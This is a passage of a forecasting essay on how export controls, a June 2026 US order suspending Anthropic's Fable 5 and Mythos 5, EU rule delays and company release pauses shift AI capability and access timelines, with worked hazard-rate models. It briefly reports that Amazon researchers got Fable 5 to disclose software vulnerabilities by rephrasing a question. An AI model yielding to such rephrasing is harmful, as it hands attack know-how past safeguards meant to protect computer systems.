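A rough calculation shows why the observed lag can't settle the argument. Suppose China has 10% of the world's compute and would have had a larger share without the controls. If methods improve with compute as Whitfill's rule assumes, the extra compute would have shortened the lag by

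ln(share without controls / 10%) / ln(4) years

where 4 is the yearly growth factor of compute. If Chinese developers would have had the same methods either way, the gain is smaller. Barnett cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. Compute and methods together then improve twelvefold a year, so 12 replaces 4 in the formula.

| China's share without controls | Lag shortened, same methods | Lag shortened, methods depend on compute |
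| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 1 month | 1.6 months |
| 20% | 3 months | 6 months |
| 40% | 7 months | 12 months |

If Chinese AI is six months behind American AI, export controls could explain almost none of that gap or all of it, depending mainly on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. They might have bought far fewer than American companies. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But a shortage of chips limits how many customers a company can serve, so the controls could be part of the reason their revenue is low.

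I don't think this evidence settles the question for either side, but it is least likely that the controls had no effect, because developers consistently report shortages and pay extra to work around them.

### Evidence that could settle it

The most useful missing figure is how much compute each Chinese developer uses, including rented chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know this without requiring suppliers to identify their customers. With several years of such data, researchers could check whether Chinese compute growth slowed after each export rule, and whether capability growth then slowed too.

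They could also compare Chinese companies with each other, as Bloom and colleagues compared British firms after the Brexit vote. Some developers rely heavily on rented foreign chips, while others own their chips or use domestic ones. If the November 2026 rule matters, the developers that rely on rented chips should fall behind the others. A national comparison would be less informative because OpenAI and Anthropic have strengthened their defences against distillation at about the same time. The Business Times' sources partly blame those defences for GLM-5.5's delay, so a general slowdown in 2027 could have either cause.

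Moonshot's own forecast offers an early test. At the company's usual pace, Kimi K3's successor would arrive around January 2027, but insiders expect mid-2027 if Moonshot loses all its foreign compute. On scaling01's estimate of Moonshot's trend, a six-month delay corresponds to about 7 points on the ECI. Forecasters should score both the date of Moonshot's next flagship and the capability of whatever it has released by then. Z.ai, for example, released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, during its own delay, and says it performs like a model three to four times its size.

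## How a rule change alters which models people can use

Anthropic's customers lost access to the company's two best models on the evening of 12 June 2026, after a US order issued that day. By contrast, researchers still disagree about how much four years of US chip controls have slowed Chinese AI. A rule on access can take effect within hours and leave people with a worse model than they had the day before. Developers' ability to build models changes over months and rarely declines, so forecasts should treat it separately from which models people can use.

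### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for everyone, while only selected organisations could use Mythos 5, to defend computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, then got Fable 5 to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and Amazon took the finding to the White House, according to Fortune (2026). Three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the US.

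*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation against diversion to foreign military intelligence. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used the first power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

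The order's legal basis was weak in one respect, because the department had advised companies three times since 2009 that remote access to software is not an export. Customers use these models over the internet and never receive a copy. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was withdrawing both models from everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Even a forecaster who had seen the letter in advance could have expected American users to keep their access.

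On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac. Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

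### Use, revenue and development during the ban

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could switch to a weaker one. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy for the loss.

The ban's effect on revenue is hard to see. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and $65 billion in July, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Those figures imply that growth slowed from roughly 40% a month earlier in the year to under 20%. The ban may have contributed, but growth of 40% a month could not have lasted long anyway.

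*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasts with AI, left its May 2027 revenue forecast for Anthropic unchanged at $93 billion. One reason was that Claude Code, Anthropic's fastest-growing product, ran on models the order didn't cover. But FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would list on the stock market by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. Anthropic listed in November 2026, about four weeks before FutureSearch's median date.

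There is no sign that the ban slowed development. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and METR later estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The order could have slowed research by keeping the new models from foreign staff, but that restriction lasted only two weeks. If a new model makes research 6% faster, as in the earlier illustration, taking it away from every researcher for two weeks would delay their work by less than a day.

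### Forecasting the return

While the ban lasted, FutureSearch published a forecast of when Fable 5 would return to American users, and updated it as news came in. *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026) records these forecasts. The median return date was first 12 July, then 7 July, then 9 July.

FutureSearch considered four explanations for the order and made a separate forecast under each. It assigned a probability of 52% to political leverage, 30% to a real worry about foreign access, 10% to an honest mistake and 8% to a truly dangerous model. The median dates under the first three fell between 3 and 9 July, and only the last was much later, at 18 September. So the forecast didn't depend much on knowing the government's motive.

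On 23 June, FutureSearch put the chance of a return by 1 July at 29%. A constant hazard rate based on the three earlier reversals of export restrictions since January 2025 would have given about 10%, with a median return date in mid-August. Judgment did better than the base rate in this one case. Polymarket traders became less accurate as the date approached, lowering their estimate from 73% on 18 June to about 30% a week later.

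FutureSearch was badly wrong about when foreign customers would get Fable 5 back. It reasoned that an order aimed at foreigners would be lifted for them last, probably in spring 2027, but they regained access on the same day as Americans.

### Early access for the government

Ten days before the ban, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The 30 days end when those partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

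The executive order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Within two weeks, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law, so someone who had relied on the order's text to rule one out would have been wrong.

The government can restrict access to a model without a formal order, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed it would first release the new models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. The company called this a short-term step and expected broader availability within weeks. Three days earlier, FutureSearch had given a 12% chance that another leading developer would receive an order like Anthropic's by the end of 2026. OpenAI's limited release would not count, because the government had only made a request and the models were not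 yet public. The result for users was similar, so a forecast about access should cover who can use a model on a given date, not whether the government has issued an order.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). In October, it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Forecasters therefore have to infer the rules from what companies do.

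### Europe's slower timetable

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, with deadlines years ahead. The EU has since postponed some of them.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bans on some uses of AI | February 2025 | In force |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | In force |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
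| AI in products that already need safety approval | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, more than eight months before the first affected deadline, and the Parliament and member states settled the new dates in 2026. Companies therefore had months of warning that the rules might take effect late, whereas Anthropic's customers had no warning of the ban. But anyone who treated the original date for high-risk uses as certain would have been wrong by 16 months.

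The delay matters more for what businesses may do with AI than for which models they can get. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants has longer to comply, but the duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule. A forecast of AI use in Europe therefore needs at least two dates, one for the model and one for the regulated use.

### Companies that hold models back

Companies can also restrict access themselves. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the public in November. At the end of that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This decision was separate from its decision to delay pretraining.

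The timing of these decisions is harder to predict than that of a law with a fixed date. Anthropic's pause ends when a technical condition is met, and outsiders can't see how close the company is to meeting it. Competition discourages long pauses, so a forecaster might expect a company to end its own pause sooner than a government would end a ban. But a company needs no legal authority to pause, and a court is unlikely to overturn the decision.

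In his September essay, Amodei describes pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators to confirm it, rather than halting training. If companies follow that approach, caution will affect their release dates more than the capabilities of their best internal models.

### The wait between building and release

Call the time between finishing a model and releasing it to the public W. If companies keep improving their models at a steady rate, then

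best public model at time t = best model in existence at time t − W

The table shows what different waits imply at recent rates, with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rising 14 points a year and the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months.

| Wait | Public models' lag on the ECI | Best horizon in existence, relative to best public horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.2 points | 1.2 times |
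| 3 months | 3.5 points | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 7 points | 3.2 times |

Public benchmarks therefore understate the frontier even in normal times. Anthropic's models give a rough idea of the gap. The company announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the public got comparable capabilities, with more safeguards, about two months later. The full delay was longer, because Anthropic had the model before announcing it.

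A constant wait lowers the level of the public trend but leaves its slope unchanged. If the wait is changing, the slope is wrong too:

growth of public models = growth of best models × (1 − increase in W per unit of time)

Suppose companies' internal models improve steadily by 14 points a year on the ECI, but the wait before release grows from one month to four over a year. Public models then improve by 14 × (1 − 3/12) = 10.5 points that year. If the wait shrinks back to one month over the next year, public models improve by 17.5 points. Someone who looks for a trend break using only public models could mistake the changing wait for a slowdown and then an acceleration in AI progress.

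A forecaster can make the wait depend on the policy regime. Let μ be the monthly rate at which a company releases a finished model when the rules allow it, λ the rate at which a freeze on releases begins, and ρ the rate at which a freeze ends. If all three are constant, the average wait for a model finished when there is no freeze is

(1 + λ/ρ) / μ

A model finished during a freeze waits 1/ρ longer on average. Suppose μ is 1 and λ is 0.05, both invented values, and take ρ = 0.47 from the recent record of reversed export restrictions. The average wait is then 1.1 months for a model finished outside a freeze and about 3.2 months for one finished during a freeze. If freezes lasted as long as a settled law, with ρ = 0.03, those waits would be 2.7 months and three years.

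The waits are uneven, which the averages don't show. In this example, a freeze interrupts only about 5% of the releases under way when the rules are permissive. The other 95% take a month on average, slightly less than the average without freezes. A forecast of a release date should therefore give the usual date and a separate, small probability of a long delay.

### Regime switch or outlier?

For most forecasts of access, the 19 days can count as an outlier. If an order like June's came once a year and lasted as long, the affected models would be unavailable on about 5% of days. FutureSearch reasons this way in a forecast for 21 May 2027, since a new emergency order would matter only if it were in effect that day. A hospital or a power company that needs a model every day should still plan for such an order.

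It is harder to say whether the government's approach to releases changed permanently. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a return to the earlier status quo, though with closer cooperation between Anthropic and the White House. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) argues that the June executive order had really created an involuntary preapproval system, and cites the limits on both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

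The second view fits the evidence better. The restriction on Fable 5 ended, but Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models, and OpenAI had already accepted a vetted first release. Those changes in enforcement amount to a regime switch, even though no law changed. The switch may be fairly mild, since Anthropic released its next models less than three months after Fable 5.

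The time between releases is a poor test of whether government review delays models. If review adds a month to every model's wait, the models still come out at the same intervals, each a month late. To detect the delay, forecasters need to know when a company finished each model and when it released it. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so they may be able to record both dates.

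## A worked AI forecast with a policy switch

Suppose a forecaster at the start of December 2026 wants to know when the best AI model will have a time horizon sixteen times as long as today's. The horizon in METR's November results was about a 40-hour work week, so the milestone is around 640 hours, or nearly four months of full-time work. A sixteenfold rise is four doublings. If each takes 3.6 months, the milestone arrives after 14.4 months, in mid-February 2028.

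That date is the no-slowdown forecast, which assumes that all four doublings take the same time. Fithian's results are consistent with this assumption for tasks longer than half an hour, but nobody knows whether it holds for tasks that take several months.

### A rule that halves the speed

The forecaster now adds one possible policy switch, a lasting rule that halves the speed of progress, with a hazard rate of 3% a month. Both the halving and the 3% are assumptions. The record since 2022 is compatible with a hazard rate anywhere from almost zero to 5% a month for a rule that binds American AI training. Whitfill and colleagues would expect progress to be half as fast if research compute grew half as fast.

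If the rule starts in month s, the remaining 14.4 − s months of progress take twice as long. The milestone then arrives in month

s + 2 × (14.4 − s) = 28.8 − s

A rule that starts in month 4 moves the milestone to month 24.8, and one that starts in month 12 moves it only to month 16.8. The rest of the forecast follows from this formula and the hazard rate.

1. The chance of no rule before the milestone is e^(−0.03 × 14.4), or 65%. In that case the milestone arrives in month 14.4.
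2. The median is also 14.4, because more than half of the probability is on that date.
3. For the mean, count the months before the rule starts, up to a maximum of 14.4. They average (1 − 0.65)/0.03, or about 11.7, so the mean arrival is 28.8 − 11.7 = 17.1 months.
4. The latest tenth of arrivals come from the earliest tenth of rules. There is a 10% chance that the rule starts within 3.5 months, so the 90th percentile is 28.8 − 3.5 = 25.3 months, in January 2029.

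The median is the same as in the no-slowdown forecast, even though there is a 35% chance of a delay. Someone who published only the median would seem to have ignored policy. The median starts to rise when the hazard rate passes 4.8% a month, because a rule before month 14.4 is then more likely than not. At 6% a month, the chance of no rule before the milestone falls to 42% and the median rises to 17.2 months.

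### A twelve-month halt

Now replace the slower rule with a halt. All progress stops for 12 months and then resumes at the old rate, and there is at most one halt. The milestone arrives in month 14.4 with probability 65% and in month 26.4 with probability 35%. The mean is

0.65 × 14.4 + 0.35 × 26.4 = 18.6 months

Nothing can arrive in month 18.6, so a regulator who hired staff for that date would be four months late without a halt or almost eight months early with one.

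Adding a margin of error to the average doesn't fix this. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives a 27% chance that the milestone arrives within two months of the average, although the true chance is zero. Month 14.4 is a better single guess than the average, because its expected error is 4.2 months instead of 5.5. But it leaves out the one-in-three chance of waiting another year.

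Uncertainty about the technology turns both dates into ranges. If the no-slowdown date has a standard deviation of two months, the distribution has a tall peak around month 14 and a lower one around month 26, with almost nothing between them. The two peaks merge only when the standard deviation is above about 4.6 months. A forecaster that unsure about the technology can draw a single broad peak, though it should still have a longer tail on the right.

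Because the slower rule can start at any time, the delay it causes ranges from zero to 14.4 months, and the distribution has a single peak followed by a long, nearly flat tail.

### From building to release

So far the forecast covers the best model in existence. A constant delay before release doesn't affect how fast public models improve, so only a change in the delay matters for them.

Suppose there is a 15% chance that a new review process adds six months to the wait, whatever happens to development. If the possible policy switch is to the slower rule, the chances of a sixteenfold rise are as follows.

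| | By month 15 | By month 18 | By month 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best model in existence | 66% | 72% | 87% |
| Best public model | 56% | 61% | 84% |

The calculation treats the two policies as independent, which they probably aren't, because a government that slows development is also more likely to hold up releases. If the extra wait occurred only under the slower rule, the chance that public models reach the milestone in month 14.4 would be 65% instead of 55%. Users would then face delays in fewer cases, but those delays would be longer on average.

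### When a bill passes one chamber

A 3% monthly hazard rate implies a 30% chance of the slower rule within a year. Suppose one chamber of Congress is about to vote on a bill that would create the rule. The forecaster thinks the bill would pass this vote in 30% of cases in which the rule starts within a year, and in 10% of the other cases. If it passes, Bayes' rule gives

P(rule within a year) = 0.3 × 0.3 / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 56%

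A 56% chance over 12 months corresponds to a hazard rate of −ln(1 − 0.56)/12, or about 6.9% a month. The chance of reaching the milestone before any rule drops from 65% to 37%, and the median moves from 14.4 to 18.7 months.

If the bill fails, the same calculation gives 25%, or 2.4% a month. The forecaster expected the bill to pass with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 16%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible updates average 0.16 × 56% + 0.84 × 25%, or about 30%, which matches the starting probability. If these don't match, the forecaster has made a mistake.

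After such a vote, a constant hazard rate becomes a poor model. The bill still has to pass the other chamber and be signed, and the law would probably name a starting date. If that date were more than 14.4 months away, the law could pass without delaying this milestone, unless companies slowed down in anticipation.

Weaker signals should change the forecast less. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. If such a statement is 1.2 times as likely when a rule is coming within a year as when it isn't, the probability of a rule within a year rises from 30% to 34%, and the hazard rate rises to 3.5% a month.

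Continuing to multiply by 1.2 for each similar event would be a mistake. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for slower progress in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. But the employees and the executives were probably reacting to the same rapid progress, so the executives' statements add less evidence than they would alone.

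### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time, and the possible policy switch is to the slower rule. The two doubling times are METR's January 2026 estimate of 89 days (2.9 months) and the 4.5 months that Lifland used in the AI Futures Project's April update.

| Change | No rule before milestone | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65% | 14.4 | 17.1 | 25.3 |
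| Hazard rate 1% a month | 87% | 14.4 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Hazard rate 6% a month | 42% | 17.2 | 19.2 | 27.0 |
| Rule cuts speed by a quarter | 65% | 14.4 | 15.3 | 18.0 |
| Rule cuts speed by three quarters | 65% | 14.4 | 22.5 | 47.1 |
| Doubling time 2.9 months | 71% | 11.6 | 13.4 | 19.7 |
| Doubling time 4.5 months | 58% | 18.0 | 22.1 | 32.5 |

The doubling time has the largest effect on the median, while the strength of the rule has the largest effect on the late dates. A forecaster who wants the most likely date should therefore work on the capability trend first, and one who needs to know how late the milestone could be should work on what the rule would do.

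Proposed policies vary widely in strength. A rule that halved the speed starting tomorrow would cause a 14.4-month delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran a much milder rule through the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly less capable.

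Superintelligence is a different milestone, but suppose for illustration that a rule also delayed it by four months, whenever the rule started. The later date would then be about month 18.5 and the mean about 15.9. Policy would barely change the forecast unless the hazard rate were much higher.

A slower trend shouldn't get as much weight as a faster one just because each has a row in the table. Todd found that most AI forecasts of the past 18 months were too slow, and Cotra, one of the more careful forecasters, made the same mistake. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Models had reached about 40 hours by November.

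The starting level matters less, because the milestone is a multiple of it. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises measured horizons by 28–47%, the equivalent of 1.3 to 2 months of progress. That correction would change the date of a fixed 640-hour milestone, but not the date of a sixteenfold rise measured the same way at both ends. ErnestScribbler also points out that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest human testers, which could bias the doubling time itself. Outsiders don't have the data to check this.

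### Where the example breaks

The constant doubling time is the weakest assumption, because AI is already speeding up AI research. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, the milestone would arrive in 10.6 months instead of 14.4. The chance of a rule before then would fall from 35% to 27%, because governments would have less time to act.

Forecasters don't agree on how to model this acceleration. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extrapolating from researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate of the current acceleration, gave February 2027. This gap of more than a year is larger than the average delay from the slower rule.

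In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that more research labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without compute running short. This counts against the strongest claims that compute limits research, though Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck somewhat later. If compute matters less than Whitfill's rule implies, halving its growth would slow progress by less than half. But if compute does become a bottleneck, the no-slowdown date is too early even without a policy change.

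Policy may also react to capability. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.8% a month during the first doubling and then doubles each time the horizon does, to 1.6%, 3.2% and 6.4%. The chance of no rule before the milestone is still 65%, since these rates average 3%. But the rule now tends to come late, when little progress is left to slow. The mean time to the milestone falls from 17.1 to 16.1 months, and the 90th percentile from 25.3 to 21. Governments that wait for alarming models before acting will therefore delay this milestone less than governments that are just as likely to act but don't wait.

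Reversals affect the mean even more. It would be only 14.8 months if the government withdrew the slower rule with probability 47% a month, its recent rate of reversing export restrictions, and could later reimpose it. The word "lasting" in the definition of the switch is therefore important. A forecaster who takes the 3% from a list of all new restrictions, most of which were brief, and then applies a permanent slowdown will put the milestone much too late.

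In the example, a switch can only delay the milestone. Looser rules or a technical breakthrough could bring it forward by speeding up progress, as reasoning models seem to have done in Epoch AI's data for 2024. If the speed doubled in month 6, the remaining 8.4 months of progress would take 4.2, and the milestone would arrive in month 10.2. A complete forecast would also assign some probability to a speedup.

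### How to report and score the forecast

Forecasters should publish the parts of a forecast as well as the total. For the final version of the example, suppose the hazard rate is still 3% a month and a switch is twice as likely to bring the slower rule as the twelve-month halt.

| Part | In the example | How to score it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No-slowdown forecast | Month 14.4, with a doubling every 3.6 months | Date each doubling until a switch happens |
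| Forecast for each regime | Slower rule from month s: 28.8 − s. Halt: 26.4 | Put in the policy that happened and compare the dates |
| Switch probabilities | 2% a month for the slower rule, 1% for the halt | Ask every month and compare with a constant rate |
| Combined distribution | 66% by month 15, 70% by 18, 79% by 24, 96% by 27 | Score each probability on its date |
| Release lag | 15% chance of six extra months | Compare the dates of completion and release |

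The combined distribution has a median of 14.4 months and a mean of 17.6. The jump from 79% to 96% comes mostly from the halt, which would put the milestone at month 26.4.

Suppose the slower rule starts in month 6 and the milestone arrives in month 20. It isn't fair to score the no-slowdown forecast of month 14.4 on its 5.6-month error, because its condition failed in month 6. The forecast for the slower rule was 28.8 − 6 = 22.8, which is 2.8 months too late. The remaining 8.4 months of progress took 14 months, so if the underlying trend held, the rule cut the speed to 60% of its old level, not the assumed 50%. The combined distribution gave a 70% chance that the milestone would arrive by month 18, which it didn't, so the squared error is 0.49. It gave a 79% chance by month 24, for a squared error of 0.04.

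One milestone isn't enough to judge a forecaster, so it helps to score each doubling along the way. The first is due in March 2027 and the second in early July. If these two take 9 months instead of 7.2 and no rule has changed, progress is running at 80% of the forecast pace, and the whole sixteenfold rise would take 18 months. The AI Futures Project revised a forecast this way when it graded *AI 2027*. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, though the group expected slower growth in compute and staff to push it even later.

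Measurement problems could undermine this whole forecast. According to Cotra, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, so a proportionally wide interval at the end of the forecast period would cover most of a sixteenfold rise. Kinniment and colleagues have since moved to longer tasks, but even those may be too short to measure a 640-hour horizon.

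The forecaster should therefore write down in advance which set of tasks counts and whether the central estimate is enough. They should date each result by the model's release, because METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model and sometimes publishes much later. METR also skips some models, so it is worth naming a backup measure. At its recent rate of 14 points a year, the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by about 17 points in 14.4 months, so the forecaster could use a 17-point rise if METR has published no usable horizon within, say, three months of the date in question.
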